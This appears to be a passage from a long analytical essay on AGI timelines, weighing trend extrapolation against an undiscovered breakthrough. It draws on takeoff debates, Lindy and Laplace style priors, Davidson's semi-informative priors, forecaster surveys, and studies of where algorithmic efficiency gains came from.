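Even a very good method usually works badly at first. One reader hoped that brain-like systems would "learn badly before they learn well", giving people a chance to see what was happening. For a while, a half-working version might also be useful enough to attract money but nowhere near superintelligent.

Byrnes answers that he can't think of anything that would hold progress back during that period. Faster hardware, extra copies and larger networks would all be available immediately, so some other obstacle would have to keep the system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work while still allowing impressive results.

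AlphaZero's history gives this reply some support, but games are an unusually easy case. A computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one perfectly. A system learning to run a business or direct a research programme would have to wait for events to happen, and good feedback could be scarce. This might be the obstacle Byrnes can't find. His best counterargument is that people learn such jobs from very little experience, and he assumes the new method would too.

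He also warns against using the history of language models to predict how slowly a new method would improve. In a July 2026 addition to his 2025 essay, he argued that language models' many years of algorithmic gains come largely from their dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. If he is right, estimates of r based on language models wouldn't apply to such a system.

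### Whether large laboratories would get there first

A small group might make the discovery but not keep its lead for long. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises an earlier version of the idea that a small group could stay ahead. It expresses puzzlement that Eliezer Yudkowsky thought an organisation as small as his own institute could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI.

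Paul Christiano made a related argument in a written exchange with Yudkowsky on takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a sudden jump. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. Once an industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars, he argued, its researchers have already found most of the easy improvements, and newcomers struggle to get far ahead.

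Byrnes thinks that large computing budgets would stop being an advantage, because the new method would need so few chips. He also expects the method to get little attention at first, because language models would do everything useful much better. A laboratory devoted to language models might dismiss an important part of the new method because it didn't improve the laboratory's products. Aircraft companies would likewise have no reason to develop a heat shield, which is essential for a spacecraft returning to Earth but useless on an airliner.

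Large laboratories could still copy the method quickly once it started to work, especially if its inventors had published it, and could run it on far more chips. This would probably make the explosion faster, since it would put the hardware overhang to use. The objection therefore does more to weaken the prediction that a small group would end up in control than the prediction that the explosion would be fast.

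### The debates of 2008 and 2021

Much of this disagreement goes back to 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. They disagreed about the possibility of a sudden discovery mainly because they had different views of how innovation works. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most and compared AI to a nuclear reaction. Hanson expected many small innovations instead and objected that Yudkowsky was presuming to know otherwise.

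The success of language models hasn't settled the matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which fits Hanson's view. But the transformer was a fairly simple idea, and much of the progress since then has come from giving it more computing power. Neither observation rules out another discovery at least as important as the transformer.

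Christiano later took over arguing for gradual progress. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a continuous acceleration spread much more widely is more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky's central example in 2021 was the difference between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery, perhaps 95 percent by his rough estimate, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He concluded that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability, and that AI researchers could stumble on such a change. Christiano had already addressed this example in his 2018 essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do want useful systems, he argued, so if general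 intelligence is valuable, they will include a weak form of it as early as they can and then improve it.

Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that general intelligence would first appear in a weak form. But he denied that this would provide years of extra time, because the developers of an exciting prototype could give it a hundred times more computing power. They could do this quickly only if that computing power were already available. Developers who had trained a prototype on a few chips could scale it up a hundredfold in days or weeks, whereas a company that had already used its largest data centre would have to build a much bigger one. So the two men's disagreement about speed depends partly on whether there is a hardware overhang.

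They also disagreed about feedback. Christiano expected AI to double the pace of AI research at some point, then to double it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. He thought a system able to improve explosively within a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could do so within a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system. Yudkowsky argued that feedback can change abruptly at a threshold, as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. A reaction that produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons for each old one shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size after 10,000 generations, while one that averages 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

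How sudden an explosion looks depends on how long each generation takes. Neutrons can go through 10,000 generations almost instantly, but a round of AI research may take weeks or months, so people would have time to notice a feedback loop that was only slightly above its threshold. Yudkowsky's comparison is more worrying if a new method takes AI far past the threshold in one step, as Byrnes expects.

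Christiano's near-term expectations have held up well. He predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually much faster programming before anything more dramatic. Yudkowsky also allowed for this gradual progress. He thought the decisive system could be a strange prototype developed outside the main part of a huge industry, much as the Wright brothers' aircraft came from a tiny part of all the work on transport. Five years of steady progress in the main part of the industry therefore can't refute his view.

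### What observers would see beforehand

The two scenarios would look quite different in the years before an explosion:

| What to watch | Trend scenario | Byrnes's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models | They keep improving, perhaps faster and faster | They may keep improving, but this doesn't show when the jump will come |
| AI's role in AI research | It takes over more of the work over months or years | It remains a helpful tool until the new method works |
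| The economy | Investment and revenue grow enormously; Christiano expects world output to double within four years first | The new method has almost no effect, because hardly anyone is using it |
| Computing power | Companies use nearly all they can get | Existing chips far exceed what the new method needs |
| The decisive method | Well known and well funded | A minor research topic with unimpressive demonstrations |

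In the trend scenario, researchers could see the feedback loop strengthening in data like those METR examined at Anthropic. In Byrnes's scenario, the same data would describe the wrong technology. A scaling law applies to a particular method. Transformers, for example, follow a different curve from the older networks they replaced, and nobody could have calculated it by extending the older curve.

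A new method can improve quickly without appearing on benchmark charts, because these charts usually show only the best score so far. Suppose the leading language model scores 80 percent on a test, and a new kind of system scores 5 percent in January, 40 percent in June and 95 percent in December. The chart would show nothing unusual until December. There might not even be a January score, since few researchers would enter such a weak system.

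Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive as AI reached the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky asked in return whether transformers had made those graphs jump, and Christiano thought they mostly hadn't. Yudkowsky then said the decisive technology might at first make little difference on familiar tasks, while improving much faster on others that few people were measuring.

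Testing the new system directly would help, but less than it does with a language model whose parameters are fixed, because, as Byrnes points out, an AI that keeps learning might fail a test and later work out how to pass it. A more useful measure would be how quickly small experimental systems learn unfamiliar things from scratch, with little data and computing power. Progress on that measure might be gradual. RoboJEPA, for example, improved smoothly with scale, and needed more than 10^22 operations of training to move simple objects in simulation. Byrnes thinks roughly twice that much computation could be enough for human-level AI with the right algorithm, but he expects systems using that algorithm to seem useful only for toy demonstrations and niche applications until shortly before they become superintelligent.

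## Estimating when an undiscovered idea will arrive

If AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made yet, that implies a long wait only when discoveries of that kind are rare. McCarthy thought that AI needed new ideas but made no claim about how rare they were, so his estimate of the wait ranged from five to five hundred years. Nuclear energy also needed a breakthrough, and physicists built a working reactor nine years after Szilard thought of a chain reaction.

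Nobody can measure progress towards an unknown idea, but we can estimate when it will arrive by looking at how long comparable ideas took. The estimate depends heavily on which ideas we count as comparable.

### Counting from the last breakthrough

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues against assuming a long wait. He first considers how big the missing discovery would have to be. He draws a family tree of AI methods, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (which he dates to 2010) to the transformer in 2017, and looks for where AGI would branch off. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Neither wants to start from nothing, so the discovery they want is about as big as the transformer, or at most as big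 as deep learning.

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Here, the thing that lasts is the gap between two breakthroughs. The reasoning behind the rule goes like this:

1. Some unknown number of years separates the last breakthrough from the next.
2. We don't know whether we are near the start or the end of this gap, so the fraction that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
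3. If t years have passed, we will wait more than x further years only if that fraction is below t/(t + x).

The chance of a longer wait is therefore:

P(wait > x) = t/(t + x)

This equals one half when x = t, so the median wait is t. It equals three quarters when x = t/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that the next breakthrough arrives within a third of the time since the last one.

| Size of the missing discovery | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
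|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Someone who is certain that language models can't become AGI should therefore still give the missing discovery a 25 percent chance of arriving by about 2029 or 2031. Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough expect AGI at about the same time. But the same formula also gives a one in ten chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than 81 years.

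Alexander considers two reasons the wait might be longer. The first is that researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown faster than almost any field before it. The second is that a discovery may take years to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though he thinks developers spent most of that time building up computing power they now have. If a new method still needed five years of development, the chance of having it in use within ten years would fall from 53 to 36 percent.

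A bigger problem is that the calculation depends on a single date. If we count the reasoning models of 2024 as an advance as big as the transformer, the median wait drops to two years. It seems odd that one breakthrough makes another look imminent, and that each year without one then lengthens the estimated wait.

Using several dates helps with this. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend a more general formula. If S breakthroughs have occurred in the T years since the first of them, the chance of waiting more than x further years is:

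P(wait > x) = (T/(T + x))^S

If deep learning and the transformer count as two breakthroughs in 16 years, the median wait for the next one is just under seven years. Alexander's family tree also includes the multilayer perceptron, a network with several layers, which he dates to 1967. Adding it raises the median to 15 years, because the calculation then includes the 43 years before deep learning. Both lists are defensible, so the median could be anywhere from 7 to 15 years.

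The next big discovery might also be the wrong one, or AGI might need several. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant rate that we don't know, Alexander's nine-year figure gives these results:

| Transformer-sized advances needed | Chance of having them all within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| One | 53% | 9 years |
| Two | 28% | 22 years |
| Three | 15% | 35 years |

So a sceptic would have a better case for a late date if they argued that AGI needs several breakthroughs, or one much bigger than the transformer, rather than just that it needs a breakthrough.

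### A discovery that nobody has made before

Nobody has produced a fundamental theory of intelligence, so we have no earlier success to base an estimate on. We can still use Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky applied to coin flips. After N attempts that all failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(N + 2) chance of success.

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If we treat each of the seventy years since then as a failed attempt to find a theory, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The chance that the next ten years all fail is:

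71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

This is about 88 percent, which leaves a 12 percent chance of a theory within ten years. The median wait is 71 years.

Alexander's nine-year figure gives 53 percent for the same ten years, although the two methods use almost the same arithmetic. Sevilla and Erdil show that if we divide time into ever shorter attempts, instead of treating each year as one attempt, the chance of waiting more than x further years after T years is T/(T + x). Alexander's figures come from the same formula. The two estimates differ because Alexander counts the 9 years since the last success, whereas Laplace's rule counts the 70 years since the first attempt.

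The right starting point depends on the discovery. Researchers have found new network designs and training methods before, so a missing learning method fits Alexander's approach. A theory from which engineers could derive an intelligent machine has no precedent, so it fits Laplace's. LeCun's full architecture and Sutton's continual learner would each be about as big a change as deep learning, which gives them a 38 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm is harder to place because he thinks it is fairly simple, but it would be far more powerful than anything researchers have found.

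Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about very hard problems. It gives the first attempt a 50 percent chance of success, so someone who applied it in 1956 would have expected to succeed within a year or two. Some of that optimism remains even after seventy failures. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every attempt alike even though better technology should make later attempts more likely to succeed.

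### Counting research effort as well as years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to fix both problems. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much work had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Using Laplace's rule, this person would have started out giving AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years.

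Davidson chose a more realistic starting point by looking at other difficult projects. His preferred version gives a 1/N chance of success in the first year and, after n years of failure, a 1/(N + n) chance in the next. His central choice was N = 300, which implies a 25 percent chance of success within a century. By the end of 2020, 64 years of failure had reduced the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. That gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule.

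The 64 years of failure made little difference, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI is not strong evidence for a long wait. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The same reasoning applies to a theory of intelligence. Seventy years without one show that it isn't easy to find, but they are weak evidence that it will take centuries more.

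The result depends mostly on N, which Davidson based on four comparisons:

| Comparison | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | about 1/300, possibly as high as 1/50 |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
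| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He considered all four comparisons weak, but found the first the most informative. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them were successes, so he had to allow for projects that failed. The figure for conjectures also predates the recent proofs by AI systems.

Davidson's starting figure is a guess about the long run. Someone who thinks a project like this has a 25 percent chance of success within a century has in effect chosen N = 300. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* rejects the whole approach because AI research has no clear first attempt to assign a probability to, but a long-run guess doesn't require identifying one. The guess is still subjective, and Davidson wrote that people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

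Davidson then counted research effort instead of years. Many more people work on AI now than in the 1960s, so there are many more chances to discover something each year. How much this shortens the wait depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish.

Suppose the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11 percent a year, about the average growth in published AI papers over the two decades to 2019. The total would be 2.8 times as large in ten years. If every year of a researcher's work has the same chance of producing a theory of intelligence, the formula from Sevilla and Erdil gives a 65 percent chance of one in that time. The median wait falls from about 70 years to less than seven.

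If research has diminishing returns, the effect could disappear. Davidson preferred to assume that each 1 percent increase in total research has the same chance of success, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of work helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. A field growing at a steady 11 percent then has the same chance of success every year, and the estimate for a theory returns to about 12 percent. Davidson based this assumption on economic evidence that research effort grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

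Growth can still shorten the wait under Davidson's assumption if AI research grows faster than research usually does. American research overall grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014. If AI research grew no faster than that, the chance of AGI by 2036 would stay at 4 percent.

| Yearly growth of AI research | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 7% | 6% |
| 11% | 8% |
| 21% | 11% |

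Growth of 11 percent is about two and a half times the usual rate, but it only doubles the chance because faster growth also means researchers have already tried and failed more often. Davidson made a similar calculation with computing power and got 15 percent. Combining all three, and allowing a 10 percent starting chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

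That figure looks low because Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI was to human ability. In 2026 there is a lot of such evidence. His method is now more useful for a missing theory, where nobody can see partial progress, than for AGI.

However, the growth of AI research as a whole overstates how much the search for a theory has grown. Most new researchers work on improving current models, and Alexander himself says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If the number of people looking for a theory has stayed about the same, each year counts equally and the 12 percent estimate still holds.

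The starting date is also debatable. Davidson considered 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Starting in 1650 lowers the chance of a theory in the next ten years to below 3 percent, while starting in 2000 raises it to 28 percent. He thought the early centuries should count for less because technology advanced much more slowly then.

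### Why a discovery may come without warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against one alternative to these formulas, which is to wait until experts say that a breakthrough is near. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

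Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something. Researchers can feel that way fifty years before a discovery or only two, so the feeling is weak evidence of the date. The discovery also depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else is further behind. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, most physicists would still have thought nuclear power was decades away.

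Warning signs may exist, but Yudkowsky expects people to keep arguing about what they mean. He compares this to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thinks no event short of AGI itself would do the same for AI, because someone can always say the latest achievement was easier than it looked.

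His historical examples are selected, as he partly acknowledges. People also said flight was decades away when it really was, and nobody remembers those forecasts. So the examples show expert pessimism is weak evidence of a long wait, not that the wait will be short. They also fit the breakthrough scenario better than the trend scenario, in which researchers can at least measure whether AI is speeding up their work.

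Yudkowsky's most useful point for estimating dates is that after each breakthrough, we remain uncertain how many more are needed for AGI. Needing two instead of one nearly halves the chance of reaching AGI within ten years. Someone who thinks researchers have just made the last breakthrough, or that they need five more, could easily be wrong.

### Combining the two scenarios

A forecaster who isn't sure whether present trends are enough can give each scenario a weight. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that trends suffice and, if they do, an 80 percent chance that they produce AGI within ten years. Suppose also that, if trends aren't enough, AGI follows as soon as someone makes the missing discovery. With Alexander's nine-year figure, the total chance of AGI within ten years is:

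0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.69

With Laplace's rule it is:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.53

The 60 and 80 percent are made up. Changing the first shows how much depends on the kind of discovery that AI needs:

| Chance that trends suffice | AGI within ten years, if the alternative is a transformer-sized advance | AGI within ten years, if the alternative is a fundamental theory |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 73% |
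| 60% | 69% | 53% |
| 30% | 61% | 33% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% |

Someone who strongly doubts current methods but thinks one new learning method would fix them should still put the chance of AGI within ten years above 50%. A forecaster can reach a low estimate only by doubting both that current trends are enough and that the missing discovery resembles past ones. The estimates in the middle column are probably somewhat too high, because they assume that a single advance is enough and that developers can use it immediately.

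Ten years without AGI would weaken the trend scenario without ruling it out. Someone who started with 60 percent confidence in that scenario should drop to about 39 percent if they used Alexander's figure for the alternative, or to about 25 percent if they used Laplace's rule. The drop is larger with Laplace's rule because ten more years without a theory are more likely under that rule than under Alexander's figure.

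Forecasters can also doubt that AGI will arrive soon while thinking the necessary discoveries are likely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) gives a 60 percent chance that researchers will make all the fundamental algorithmic advances in time. The total falls below 1 percent because the paper multiplies this figure by the chances of nine other steps, and because it counts only AGI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

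### The dates people give

Sarma and colleagues describe scaling maximalists, who expect AGI by the early 2030s, and paradigm shift advocates, who disagree among themselves. Advocates who think a few targeted innovations would be enough mostly expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while those who want a more radical departure say the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the technology but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. Their dates are for economic transformation, so they don't conflict with the other groups' forecasts of when AGI will exist.

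The table compares the formulas with surveys and other forecasts:

| Forecast | What has to happen | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's rule, 2026 | An advance the size of the transformer | 2029 | 2035 |
| Alexander's rule, 2026 | An advance the size of deep learning | 2031 | 2042 |
| Laplace's rule, 2026 | A fundamental theory of intelligence | 2050 | 2097 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, February 2026 | AGI, as defined by four conditions | 2029 | 2033 |
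| Survey of AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | – | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can fully automate all labour | – | 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |

Paradigm shift advocates who want targeted innovations give dates close to the medians from Alexander's rule, so at least some people who think AI needs a breakthrough don't expect a very long wait.

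80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the Metaculus figures. Sarma and colleagues note that the site's median forecast for AGI was about 2070 as recently as 2020, and that its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many other definitions.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the researcher survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents put full automation of jobs 69 years after the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task, even though such machines could presumably do every job. The time needed to put the technology to use may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. In an earlier survey that Yudkowsky cites, two similar wordings of a question gave estimated waits of 44 and 121 years. He took this as a sign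 that people were producing numbers for something they couldn't estimate.

The expert panel is newer and used a stricter definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90 percent of human professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists. The dates in the table assume this happens. Without that assumption, the panel's figures imply a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave the same 80 percent chance and a slightly earlier median of 2047.

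The researchers surveyed in 2023 and the experts surveyed in 2026 both gave a median forecast of 24 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention evidence, from a limited set of past predictions, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. This pattern could be reasonable, though it looks like a bad habit, if AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared waiting for such a discovery to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the correct forecast is an average of twenty more rolls.

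The panel was too cautious about measurable progress. It expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting benchmarks well doesn't seem to make people agree on when AGI will arrive, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Some people who expect AGI later accept that scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores measure progress towards it.

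The panel's figure of about 20 percent by 2039 is far below the 53 and 69 percent in the illustration. Among the combinations above, it is closest to a 10 percent chance for trends with a fundamental theory as the alternative. The strict definition and the requirement that most of the panel agree probably explain part of the difference. But if the experts meant that trends will probably fail and that one new learning method would then be enough, their dates are much later than the history of such methods suggests.

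## Whether breakthroughs are already part of the trend, and whether AI can make the next one

Present trends and a missing discovery may overlap as routes to an intelligence explosion, although a forecaster who gives them weights of 60 and 40 percent treats them as alternatives. AI may have improved steadily only because researchers kept making breakthroughs, in which case extending the trend already assumes more of them. And if AI built by present methods can find the missing idea, present trends could still start an explosion, though it would come later.

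### Steady growth from a series of breakthroughs

Ray Kurzweil built his forecasts on the idea that breakthroughs keep a trend going. He counted five kinds of computing hardware in the twentieth century: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits. But another kind took over each time, and computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially through all five.

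Growth stays steady only if the new curves arrive on time. Suppose each kind of hardware can become 100 times better than the last, and a new kind takes over every ten years. Growth then averages 100^(1/10), or 1.58-fold a year. If one kind arrives five years late, growth over the fifteen years before it arrives averages 1.36-fold a year, with hardly any in the last five.

Kurzweil thought long delays between technologies unlikely, because researchers look for a successor when a technology's progress slows, and they can use the old machines to design the new ones. But a successor doesn't always arrive. Piston-engined aircraft were close to their top speed by the 1940s, and jets then went more than four times as fast. But the current speed record for jets was set by an American spy plane in 1976, and no new technology has replaced jets since.

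Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, apart from his estimate of how long a new paradigm will take to arrive. He thinks new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning more computing power into better results. If language models reach that point, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the many alternatives already proposed, until one works and progress resumes. He concludes that a new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop and advance at the same rate, so extrapolating from language models could give the right date for AGI even if they never become AGI.

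AI has previously stalled for much longer than a few months. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. The market collapsed late in the decade, and deep learning did not take off for about another twenty years. Neural networks were a known alternative at the time, but computers were too slow and data too scarce for them to take over. Alexander's argument is more plausible today because a laboratory could immediately give a promising alternative enormous computing power, but it still assumes that one of the known alternatives works.

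### What the transformer and reasoning models did to the curve

The transformer is a good test of both arguments because it replaced an established design. Before 2017, most leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process a text in order and keep a summary of what came before. A transformer can use any earlier part of the text directly. It can also process all parts of a training text at once, which suits modern chips.

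Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the transformer's effect in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They used more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how the computation needed to reach a given loss had changed. It fell about 22,000-fold, halving roughly every nine months. They credited the transformer with about two years' worth of this progress. By that estimate, the transformer was a large advance, but progress was already rapid, and someone who extended the earlier trend in 2016 would not have been far wrong.

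Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came to a very different conclusion. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They found most of the rest by comparing LSTMs with transformers at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew as they used more computation.

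A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is the computation used in training and b is larger than a. To match the new design, the old one needs C^(b/a) of computation, so the advantage of the new design is:

G = C^(b/a − 1)

If b/a is 1.25, G grows as C^0.25, so a ten-thousandfold increase in computation makes the advantage ten times larger. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the increase would take between six and seven years, and measured efficiency would rise tenfold over that time without any new invention.

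With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. So the transformer kept efficiency rising for years after 2017 rather than causing a sharp change that year, and researchers who stayed with LSTMs would have fallen further behind each year. The steady trend in efficiency depended on a single discovery. This supports Kurzweil's picture, but it also means the trend could have flattened without that discovery.

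Reasoning models are a clearer case of one method taking over from another. Mowshowitz concludes that while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed from 2023 to late 2025, the company's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. The months of confusion Alexander described never happened, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, two months before the press reported that larger pretraining runs were disappointing.

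But on most of Epoch AI's measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary models before them. Pretraining, the older method, still had room to improve, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly in 2026. Better pretraining also helps reasoning models, because they start from a pretrained transformer.

Alexander's claim that progress resumes where it stopped therefore held up well in both cases, but his claim that it resumes at the same rate held up less well. The two cases are also a biased sample because both are successes. We study the transformer because it worked, and we have no list of the missed discoveries that would have kept other technologies growing.

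### Where the efficiency gains came from

Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to very few. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the Gundlach study, attributes less than 10 percent of the total gain for the largest models of 2025 to innovations that help equally at every scale.

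Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view by going through the innovations one at a time. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, after the transformer, have together produced less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to the mixture of experts and a factor of less than 1.5 to five other well-known changes combined.

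He then checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that performs about as well as GPT-2 did in 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Rough factor | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
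| Cheaper hardware | 6x | How long chips keep improving |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | The supply of new ideas |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | 2.5x | A chip can't be more than fully busy |
| Better training data | 8x | The supply of experts and stronger models to produce it |

Byrnes chose these factors to match the total, so the table shows only that his account is possible. He says he wrote the analysis quickly and has never trained a language model. He also leaves reinforcement learning out of the efficiency figures. A reader of the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that it should be included, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger model trained without it. If we count it, reasoning models are one of the largest efficiency gains of the decade and add one more breakthrough to the record.

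Patel and Han (2026) tested the importance of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a two-millionth of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, so the experiments would have missed much of the benefit of any change that helps more at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the measured gains include better data.

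The best view of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR's *Notes* describe an April 2026 study that classified the human and AI contributions to the contest. In a later study, METR found that the average proportional speed-up from each contribution had stayed about the same since January 2025, as had the work behind it. This surprised METR, which had expected improvements to get harder to find.

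METR estimates that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work. Halving the training time would take about 70 such improvements, or 1,100 hours, which is roughly half a year of work for one person. Progress in the contest therefore looks like the steady accumulation that Genewein and colleagues describe. But the contest keeps the size of the task nearly constant, so it would not reward a change that helps mainly at large scale. A contest like this one can detect only small improvements, even if progress also includes a few large discoveries.

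### Extending a trend that contains a few large discoveries

If much of the gain in efficiency depends on growing compute, forecasters can't treat algorithms and compute as independent. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that three-quarters of the doublings in efficiency came from changes that help more at scale. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use, compute grows 3.75-fold a year and efficiency threefold. If companies stopped increasing their spending, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year and efficiency only about 1.7-fold. Effective compute would then grow about 2.5-fold a year, instead of the 4.5-fold we would get if efficiency kept growing threefold. Growth that now takes 10 years would take about 25 years rather than 15.

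A trend is also less reliable when it depends on rare discoveries. If improvements arrive at random and average 100 a decade, the actual number will usually be within about 10 percent of that. If they average two a decade, there is a 14 percent chance that the next decade will have none. Some large gains, such as the one from correcting the balance between model size and training text, also can't be repeated.

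The effect on a software intelligence explosion is harder to judge, because in that scenario the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the history could support arguments for or against such an explosion. The history counts against one if past progress came largely from giving existing ideas more compute, because estimates of r would then attribute gains to researchers that they could not repeat on fixed hardware.

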